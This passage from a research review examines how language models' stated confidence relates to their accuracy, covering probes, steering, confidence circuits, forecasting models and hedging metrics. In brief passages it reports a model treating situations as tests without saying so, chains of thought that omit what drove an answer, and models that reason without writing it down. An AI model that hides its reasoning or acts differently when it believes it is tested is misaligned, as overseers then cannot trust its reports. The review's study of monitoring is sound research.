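Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. In the first pass, the probe predicts the model's accuracy on a question, and isotonic regression adjusts this prediction using other questions with known results. In the second pass, the model answers the rating-only prompt with steering applied. A table made in advance lists the average rating that each steering strength produces, so if the prediction is 30%, the program applies the strength that gives an average rating of 30%. The final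 confidence is the average of 50 ratings.

| Model, on mathematics problems | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper summarizes this as an improvement of 4 to 7 times, which doesn't match its own figures. The average distance between confidence and accuracy on individual questions also shrank, for example from 0.202 to 0.105 for Llama-3.1-8B.

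All the new information in the corrected rating comes from the probe. Steering only makes the model write a number that the program has already computed, and a developer could show users that number without generating 50 ratings. Miao and Ungar don't report how well calibrated the probe's prediction is by itself. They also adjusted that prediction using known results but didn't adjust the stated confidence they compared it with. In the previous section, one signal's entire lead in calibration came from recalibrating it and not the other, so it is unclear how much of this improvement requires access to the activations.

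Directions that control stated confidence in the base models also controlled it in the post-trained versions. Miao and Ungar infer from this that post-trained models still have their accuracy information and are overconfident because they fail to use it. But they tested only whether control over the stated number carried over, not whether the accuracy probe did. The middle-layer probes that still detected many of Mistral-7B's errors after DPO are better evidence for their interpretation.

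### Where stated confidence comes from

When a model is asked to rate its confidence in an earlier answer, it could assess the answer then or retrieve an assessment it had already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases. A token's activations can't depend on later text, so any confidence found at the line break must have formed before the model read the request for a rating.

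Steering at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon, where the model is about to write the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also erased the answer by replacing its tokens' input values with averages, which lowered confident ratings to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activations in a single layer at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Doing the same one token later recovered none. In another test, they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. It fell by more than when the copied activations came from another high-confidence question.

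A shorter prompt let Kumaran and colleagues trace the information behind the rating by blocking connections between tokens. Blocking the connection from the line break to the final colon changed 21% of the ratings. Blocking the direct connections from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. So in these experiments, the model mostly retrieved an assessment it had already made. They found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. In Magistral, information about the later rating built up during the chain of thought and was strongest at its end.

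They then tested whether this assessment is just a summary of the token probabilities. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variation in the ratings when Gemma answered and rated in the same run, and 8.4% when it rated the answer in a separate run. Six measures based on token probabilities, including the lowest and the first, together explained 10%. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

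Gemma's ratings of the same answers in the two runs had a correlation of 0.63, so one set explained only 40% of the variation in the other. The shares above look less extreme compared with that 40%, but token probabilities still explained far less.

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. It draws on information that token probabilities lack, but Gemma's stated confidence was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers than its average log-probability on the same task, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

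### A circuit that raises confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They studied two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the model's preference for high ratings as the average logit of several high numbers minus that of several low ones. They replaced wrong answers in the conversation with correct ones and measured how much this preference changed. They searched for the parts that raise confidence using only the cases where the correct answer sharply reduced the preference.

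The effect was concentrated in a small part of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 3,000 most important of about 528,000 connections reproduced at least 70% of it, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high ratings on two datasets. Eight of the ten most important components were the same on all three datasets.

A control experiment explains why a correct answer lowered the model's confidence. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with "politician", which is correct, "political leader", which is also accepted, "priest", which is wrong but plausible, and "board game", which is unrelated. Across all questions, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.50 with the correct answer, 8.24 with the accepted alternative, 7.71 with the plausible wrong answer and 8.68 with the unrelated one. The circuit therefore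 doesn't detect errors, and it seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model itself gave. This agrees with Kim and Kang's finding that stated confidence barely differed between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

The circuit is only part of the system behind stated confidence. For some wrong answers, inserting the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components in those cases were entirely different. Zhao and colleagues ran both checks on one model and one dataset.

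Weakening the circuit greatly reduced overconfidence. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, steering ten components lowered the ECE from 0.570 to 0.020. But raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, even as it lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020. This suggests that, as the ECE improved, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

Platt scaling, a much simpler method, calibrated the ratings better than intervening on the circuit. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into an estimate of accuracy, and needs only questions with known answers. In the four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, ECE was between 0.008 and 0.036 with Platt scaling, compared with 0.018 to 0.103 with the best intervention on the circuit. They present their own method as evidence about the cause of overconfidence, not as the best way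 to correct it.

### Whether the model knows but doesn't say

Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their probe shows that accuracy is predictable from the activations. Saying that the model knows its accuracy is a stronger claim, because the probe was trained on grades that the model never received.

Suppose the activations for the bridge question record that the bridge is obscure, and that the model is usually wrong about obscure bridges. The probe learns from the grades to predict low accuracy when a bridge is obscure. It would then predict errors successfully even if nothing in the network connected obscurity with error.

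Difficulty could have the same effect as obscurity. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems, partly using the success rates of human contestants. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared probes for human difficulty with probes for the model's own success rate. The probes for human difficulty scored between 0.83 and 0.87, while those for the model's success rate scored only between 0.40 and 0.64. Probes also predicted the success of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, less well when it reasoned for longer. A probe that reads activations before the answer exists, like that of Miao and Ungar, may therefore rely mainly on how hard a question looks. Such a probe is still useful for deciding which questions to check, but it can't tell a good answer to a hard question from a bad one.

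Some evidence suggests that probes find more than this. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and compared them with a classifier that used only the text of the question. The probes outperformed the classifier on other datasets, so the activations contained information about the model's chances of being right that the classifier couldn't get from the wording. On one of those datasets, the probe had a sizeable advantage only with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

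Base models also provide evidence that doesn't depend on probes. When they answer directly, the frequency of an answer often matches its accuracy. This suggests that a network can contain usable information about its own reliability, though it isn't evidence that the accuracy probe reads the same information.

Probes often fail on new kinds of questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) attributes part of this to shortcuts that work on only one dataset. In three post-trained models, small non-linear probes trained on trivia beat conventional probes in five of six tests on other datasets. They also beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC on the original dataset, so a single direction may miss some of the information. Miao and Ungar tested their accuracy probe on held-out questions, but their reported tests on other datasets used the steering direction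 for stated confidence.

A probe can also seem to find a pattern where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Under standard statistics, regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Probing can likewise produce plausible results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the same probe on an untrained network and comparing the results would help rule this out.

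Activations may contain information that has no effect on the output. Kumaran and colleagues could use activations at many positions to predict whether an answer was correct, including at the token after the line break, where their interventions had no effect. They warn against drawing conclusions from probes without such interventions. Miao and Ungar intervened on the direction for stated confidence but not on the direction for accuracy, so it is unknown whether the network uses the accuracy direction.

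The evidence supports a narrower claim, that activations contain information a developer could use to produce more accurate confidence estimates. The probe only has to work on the questions users ask, whether or not the model knows anything. The same limits apply to the probes on a forecasting model covered in the next section. All three main studies used fairly small models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether their two directions would be as separate in larger ones.

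### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that needs no labeled data. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. A tool like this might also reveal doubt that a model leaves out of its answer.

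However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could help rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards research that is likely to help safety work within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought. Lindsey worries that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, and considers it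 increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring that reads the activations.

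## A forecasting model that leaves out part of what it has computed

When a model reasons before it answers, uncertainty can disappear if the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer, or if the answer omits a doubt in the reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that forecasts news events, which the company Eternis built from Qwen3-8B with a form of RLVR.

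Some of the researchers work for Eternis and the others for Goodfire, an interpretability company whose AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback. Both companies stand to gain if probes improve forecasts, which is a reason to examine closely how the comparisons were made.

### The forecaster and its probe

The questions come from OpenForesight, a public dataset. One question is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, and the answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court. Most prompts include five news articles. The model writes a chain of thought, a short answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. A second language model judges whether the answer matches what happened.

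The prompt also explains the scoring, which is the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues minus 1, so the best policy is again to state the true probability. But the forecaster's stated confidence averaged about 50%, while it was right about 37% of the time. Its confidence also didn't fall as its samples disagreed more. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 cut the average share of samples giving the most common answer from 66% to 30%, but average stated confidence stayed near 50%.

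The main probe here combines activations from the whole prompt and chain of thought, whereas Miao and Ungar's probes used the activations at one token. For each token, it measures the activations along two sets of 64 directions and multiplies every value from one set by every value from the other. It then averages the products over all tokens, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers showing which pairs of features tend to be active together. A linear classifier, trained on forecasts with known outcomes, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the forecast is right.

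Sarfati and colleagues tried three types of probe in each of 36 layers at seven points in the reasoning, for a total of 756 combinations. They chose the best combination by its scores on the same test questions they used for the main result, so the reported figures probably overstate its performance slightly.

### An exaggerated scale

The test had 302 questions with ten forecasts each. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated. The table also includes two general-purpose models from the GLM family, which the researchers tested without further training.

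| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The forecaster's stated confidence ranked right forecasts above wrong ones as well as the probe did, and only its scale was wrong. Rescaling it would therefore correct much of the error without access to the activations. Sarfati and colleagues didn't try this on the forecasts, so only the probe had the benefit of known outcomes.

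They did make the fairer comparison on competition mathematics, using a Qwen3-8B they trained with the method of Ma and colleagues. After recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked solutions better than any other signal, with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probabilities.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". On the main test, however, the forecaster's self-report ranked forecasts as well as the probe did. The GLM models fit the conclusion better, since their probes also ranked forecasts better than their self-reports did. Part of the probe's lead in GLM-4.7-Flash may have come from draft answers in the chain of thought. Without those cases, the lead shrank to 0.055 and its confidence interval included zero. In GLM-4.5-Air, the probe kept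 a clear lead of 0.110 after a similar check.

The forecaster's stated confidence also ranked its forecasts less reliably on unfamiliar questions, with AUROC falling to 0.587 on a set based on Al Jazeera's news coverage. The probe's ECE rose to 0.140 on that set, but the probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.178.

### Removing and planting evidence

The researchers tested whether the chain of thought reflects the evidence behind a forecast by removing one news article at a time from 354 prompts and rerunning the model. This gave 1,303 comparisons. The average stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of them. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. Across all comparisons, the change in probability and the change in reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215.

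The 23% may include many chance results, because each average came from only three responses. If the stated probability varied between responses with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, and would exceed 0.05 more than half the time even if the article had no effect. The measure of reasoning also compares only words and character sequences, so it can miss a short change that reverses an argument.

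A probe gave some evidence that the reasoning had left something out. In 78.5% of the 107 cases, its estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability. An omission isn't necessarily a lie, though Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector. If this probe used activations from the responses themselves, as the main one did, its estimate would also reflect random differences between those responses. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from the text. Agreement with the final forecast therefore doesn't show that the article changed an earlier, hidden assessment.

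The forecaster acknowledged planted evidence much more often. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned it but resisted it on 14.7%. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5%, or 12 questions. This count understates the omissions, because a question counted as cited if even one of three responses cited the article. Of the individual responses that followed the article, 3.8% didn't mention it.

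These rates can't be compared directly with the 23%, because one test looked for citations and the other for any change in wording. It may also be easier for the model to mention an article that is present than to reflect that one is missing. The model followed a fabricated article on more than four fifths of the questions, so mentioning the articles did little to protect its forecasts.

### Forecasts made before the reasoning

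In another experiment, the researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning block, which forced it to answer at once. Its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from Al Jazeera.

Reasoning barely changed stated confidence either. Confidence with reasoning and confidence without it had a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions on the main test, and neither was systematically higher. Miao and Ungar had suggested that solving a problem interferes with rating one's confidence, but these forecasts show little sign of that. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

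Reasoning did make the model more committed, raising the probability of the leading answer on 67% of questions when the candidates were held fixed. The spread of candidates before reasoning was a more useful warning of a wrong answer. In the third of questions with the least spread, immediate answers were right 54% of the time, compared with 9% in the third with the most. The articles for the widely spread questions contained the correct answer only 5% of the time, and longer reasoning couldn't supply the missing facts. The researchers used the spread to decide when to skip reasoning, which cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

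Other tasks depend more on the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two Qwen models on school mathematics problems that they eventually solved. When stopped after the first step, the models could give the right answer in fewer than 5% of cases. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which shares two authors with the forecasting study, used probes on DeepSeek-R1. The probes could predict the model's final answer to general-knowledge questions before the reasoning began, but on graduate-level science questions the answer became predictable only gradually, during the reasoning.

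*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that on some tasks, a probe placed just before the model mentions an option may detect the option the model is about to write instead of its final choice. The forced-answer test avoids this problem by having the model produce an answer. It shows that the model could reach most of its forecasts without written reasoning, but the reasoning may still have affected the forecasts when the model did write it.

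The evidence on stated confidence is also mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, and attributed this to the models adjusting their confidence during the chain of thought. The forecasting model may have had less to adjust, because most of the relevant information was already in the prompt.

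### Why the final answer looks certain

The probability of an answer after reasoning measures something different from its probability before. Averaged over all the chains of thought that the model might write,

P(answer | question) = sum of P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning).

Suppose that, for the bridge question, 60% of chains of thought conclude that the year was 1912, 30% conclude 1913 and 10% conclude 1911. In the final sentence, the model gives the year it has argued for a probability of 0.99 and the other two 0.005 each. The overall probability of 1912 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.005, or about 0.6. But in every run, the model gives the year it argued for a probability of 0.99, including the 40% of runs that argue for a year other than 1912. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes, and the probability of the final tokens no longer includes it.

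*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one and 0 if the confidence ranking is random. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement among ten samples |
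|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Reasons when prompted | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

As accuracy rose, the probability of the answer became useless for finding errors, while agreement between samples became much more useful. Agreement compares separate chains of thought, so it can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a single chain. But on photographs of pets, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, agreement's score fell from 0.525 to 0.264 with prompted reasoning.

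To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images where the chain of thought had mentioned the final answer, masked each mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer chains of thought went with lower confidence, so length wasn't the cause. The results on mathematics were harder to interpret because masking random tokens also damaged the ranking.

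The strength of the effect depends on the model. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked models whether certain objects were present in photographs and used the entropy of the answer to separate false "yes" answers from correct ones. The AUROC was 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and 0.492 for the version trained to reason, but 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B, another reasoning model. Averaging entropy over the chain of thought instead raised the AUROC to 0.647 for the Qwen reasoning model and 0.759 for GLM. These figures rest on only 34 and 35 false "yes" answers, but they suggest that some of the missing uncertainty remains in the earlier tokens.

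### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, examined where those earlier tokens carry useful information. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They trained the first to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, the second with GRPO, and the third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities.

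Their measure of confidence is the average of −ln p over the few most probable next tokens. It is higher when one token is much more probable than the others. For two candidates, the average is 0.69 if each has probability 0.5, but 2.31 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, because −ln p is large for the unlikely token.

Before the reasoning, they used this confidence to predict which problems the model would solve by majority vote. After the reasoning, they kept the 10% of solutions with the highest average confidence and took the vote among those. The figures are averages over four sets of competition and school mathematics problems.

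| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote over all solutions | Accuracy, vote over most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, confidence measured before the reasoning ranked problems worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.320. It still contains information, since reversing the order would give 0.680, the best value in that column, but a developer would need to know in advance that the order was reversed. The measure also comes only from the prediction of the response's first token, so it may reflect doubt about how to begin the solution more than doubt about solving it. In Sarfati and colleagues' forced-answer test, by contrast, the probabilities before reasoning were for actual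 answers.

The same model's confidence over the finished solutions was the most useful of all. Li and colleagues found that its confidence was similar for right and wrong solutions at the start, but differed once it had committed to an approach. This is consistent with the results on answer probability, because an average over a whole solution includes all the choices made on the way to the answer and gives little weight to the answer's few tokens. Using only the last 40% of each solution raised voting accuracy slightly further, to 63.3%.

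The gain of 5.4 points from confidence voting came mostly from two small sets. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a gain of between three and four problems, and from 83.2% to 86.7% on the 500 problems of MATH500. Wang and colleagues had found that GRPO made sequence confidence steadily less reliable for telling which solutions were right. They tracked how well confidence ranked solutions during a training run, while Li and colleagues measured voting accuracy at the end with a different formula. A signal could therefore get worse during training and still improve a vote.

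On-policy distillation had nearly the opposite effect. Confidence was informative early in a solution, but later the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. Filtering by average confidence therefore removed good solutions. Imitation kept a modest confidence gap between right and wrong solutions during most of the reasoning, which made confidence useful for stopping bad attempts early. On the 2024 AIME, stopping low-confidence solutions until only 30% of the tokens remained raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

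A model's uncertainty over the first few hundred tokens of a solution can reveal many errors. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracked token uncertainty as five small models solved school mathematics problems. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. A classifier trained on the shape of this decline distinguished the two with an AUROC of up to 0.807 using the whole solution and up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens.

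### Doubt in the reasoning text

Most commercial services don't expose token probabilities for the reasoning, but the wording of the reasoning can also signal an error. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) counted hedges in 5,455 chains of thought from seven models on multiple-choice questions in science, logic and other subjects. For each model, they built a list of hedging phrases from 90 chains of thought, without using the correct answers.

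When the reasoning contained no hedge, which was the case for 25.4% of the questions, the answer was right 96.1% of the time. The models were right on about 80% of all questions, which implies about 75% for those with at least one hedge in the reasoning. Pandey and colleagues attribute 46 of the 54 errors made without a hedge to faulty grading or ambiguous questions, and give a corrected accuracy of 99.4%. But they rechecked only the answers marked wrong, and the same grading faults could have made some wrong answers count as right.

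Another measure divides the number of hedges by one plus the number of phrases that announce a check, such as "let me verify". Three hedges give a ratio of 3 with no checks and 1 with two. This ratio averaged an AUROC of 0.751, about the same as stated confidence at 0.745 and the entropy of ten sampled answers at 0.741. Combining the ratio with stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.790, so the reasoning contained doubt that the stated confidence didn't fully reflect.

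The method failed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced only seven texts without a hedge, and three of those led to wrong answers. The researchers had only summaries of the reasoning for Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The method still worked well for Claude, with 98.1% accuracy on the 53.3% of questions for which its text contained no hedges.

Hedges in reasoning are partly a matter of style. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on long chains of thought. On graduate-level questions, the fine-tuned model's text sounded less decisive to a judge (0.463, down from 0.804), but its confidence computed from token probabilities was higher (0.787, up from 0.739). *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that sentences opening with words such as "wait"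 were about as common after a model had settled on its answer as before. Hedges can therefore help predict errors across many questions even if an individual hedge doesn't show that the model is undecided at that point.

A program that keeps only the answer loses this signal. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong final answers, and hedging in final answers separated right from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models and questions differ from those of Pandey and colleagues, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.751 doesn't measure how much the last step removes.

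In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) showed models videos whose outcome was impossible to determine, for example because a wall blocked the view, and compared the reasoning with the final answer in the same response. Of about 100 unsupported answers from the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, 24% left out doubt that the chain of thought had expressed. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found the same pattern in problems with necessary information missing. Most reasoning models flagged the problem as possibly unsolvable early on, but they seldom declined to answer.

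Changing the prompt restored much of the missing caution. With a standard prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined to answer 29% of the unanswerable cases in Pramono and colleagues' test. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it declined 74%. The share of answerable questions it wrongly declined rose only from 1.4% to 5.5%.

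## Hedging words and the confidence behind them

Even when a model expresses doubt in its answer, the wording may not match how unsure it is. Researchers can check a hedge against the model's accuracy or against its own uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a different answer if asked again. These standards can conflict when a model is confident but wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) imagine a model that has absorbed a false claim from conspiracy forums and is very confident of it. Hedging that claim would reflect the model's accuracy but misrepresent its confidence.

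They judge a model's hedging by how well it matches the model's own uncertainty, and they call this match faithfulness. Their main reason is practical. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could match its accuracy only by hedging every answer equally, but it can in principle always draw on the variation among its answers to the same question.

### A formula for faithful wording

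The measure compares two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording. Confidence is the share of repeated samples that don't contradict it. For an answer with n claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × sum of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims.

Suppose 12 of 20 sampled answers give 1912 as the year the bridge opened and the other eight give different years, so the model's confidence in 1912 is 0.6. The plain statement "It was 1912" has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean 0.7, "It was probably 1912" scores 1 − |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.9. Expressing too much doubt also lowers the score. "I'm really not sure, but it might have been 1912", read as 0.3, scores 0.7.

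Yona and colleagues count contradictions between sampled answers instead of matches, so "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" don't count against each other as Barack Obama's birthplace. But they also don't count a refusal as a contradiction. If a model declined to answer in 15 of 20 samples and answered 1912 in the other five, its measured confidence in 1912 would be 1.0, and a plain "It was 1912" would get a perfect score.

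Decisiveness is harder to measure because it depends on how readers interpret an answer. Yona and colleagues had Gemini Ultra estimate it from a few examples, one of which gives "I think" a value of 0.8. The estimates broadly agreed with a survey of how people read 18 probability phrases. But Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 300 hedged answers in *MetaFaith* and found a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings. With their own prompt and a newer judge model, the correlation was 0.67.

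Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, objected that 18 phrases can't represent the variety of real hedges, and collected 50,000 human ratings of 10,000 hedged answers. On the answers they kept for testing, the original scoring prompt typically missed the average human rating by about 17 points out of 100, even with GPT-5 as the judge. A small model trained on human ratings missed by about 7. These errors probably understate the difficulty, because the team discarded about three quarters of the ratings as too far from the mean for the intended level of confidence.

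### How much a constant hedge can score

A model that never hedges looks faithful on easy questions because its confidence there is high. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, average the faithfulness within each group, and then average the groups with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). If a model never hedges, its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the whole range. They use 0.5 as the baseline and state that wording answers at a random level of decisiveness gives the same score.

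The formula gives a less reassuring picture. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, and the model's confidence covers the full range, the score is

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2.

| Wording | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer plain | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "I think" in every answer | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| "Possibly" in every answer | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Chosen at random, all levels equally likely | 0 to 1 | 0.67 |

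A model that added "possibly" to every sentence would score 0.75 regardless of its confidence. A rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 may therefore mean that a model has learned when to hedge, or only that it hedges more. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence would distinguish these two cases.

### Asking models to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions. Without instructions to hedge, the models produced no hedges, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Instructions to hedge when uncertain raised the best scores to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, but the correlation between wording and confidence stayed weak. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and didn't hedge others that changed from sample to sample.

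These models are long out of date, but *MetaFaith* found similar results in 16 later ones, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The ten datasets ranged from trivia to mathematics. Average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54 when the models weren't asked to hedge, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. The exact wording of the request made little difference. Twelve elaborate strategies, such as assigning the model a persona or promising it a reward, added at most 0.08 on average.

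The comparison also included base models, which helps test whether post-training removes hedges. When not asked to hedge, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47 and the post-trained version 0.52. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.45 and 0.51. The three post-trained stages of Tülu 3 scored 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. Base models' answer frequencies often match their accuracy, but the models don't express this information in words. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) attributes this to pretraining on authoritative text from the internet. Post-training is therefore not the only cause of unhedged wording, though raters' preferences may reinforce it.

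Liu and colleagues then tried prompts inspired by metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking. The most effective kind described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. The prompts, written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no request and up to 0.24 over a simple one, with little loss of accuracy. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

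On PopQA, the new prompts raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Prompts that gave examples of hedges but didn't mention self-awareness raised it to 0.69. Across the four models tested with these simpler prompts, they produced between half and four fifths of the gain. The models may have needed words for expressing doubt more than encouragement to examine themselves. No PopQA score was above 0.75, so the scores don't establish that the models hedged the answers that needed it.

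The prompts have worked less well in later studies. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested them on newer models in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, using a revised cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model has. GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The prompts lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points in two small models. Gani and colleagues found that the prompts made almost no difference to the faithfulness of reasoning models' chains of thought.

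### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

All these scores assume that a hedge means what people take it to mean. A model might use "likely" only for answers it repeats 90% of the time. People would underestimate its confidence, but the word would still be informative, and a developer could publish a table converting the model's hedges to percentages.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such a table would work. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each model, dataset and hedge, they computed the marker internal confidence:

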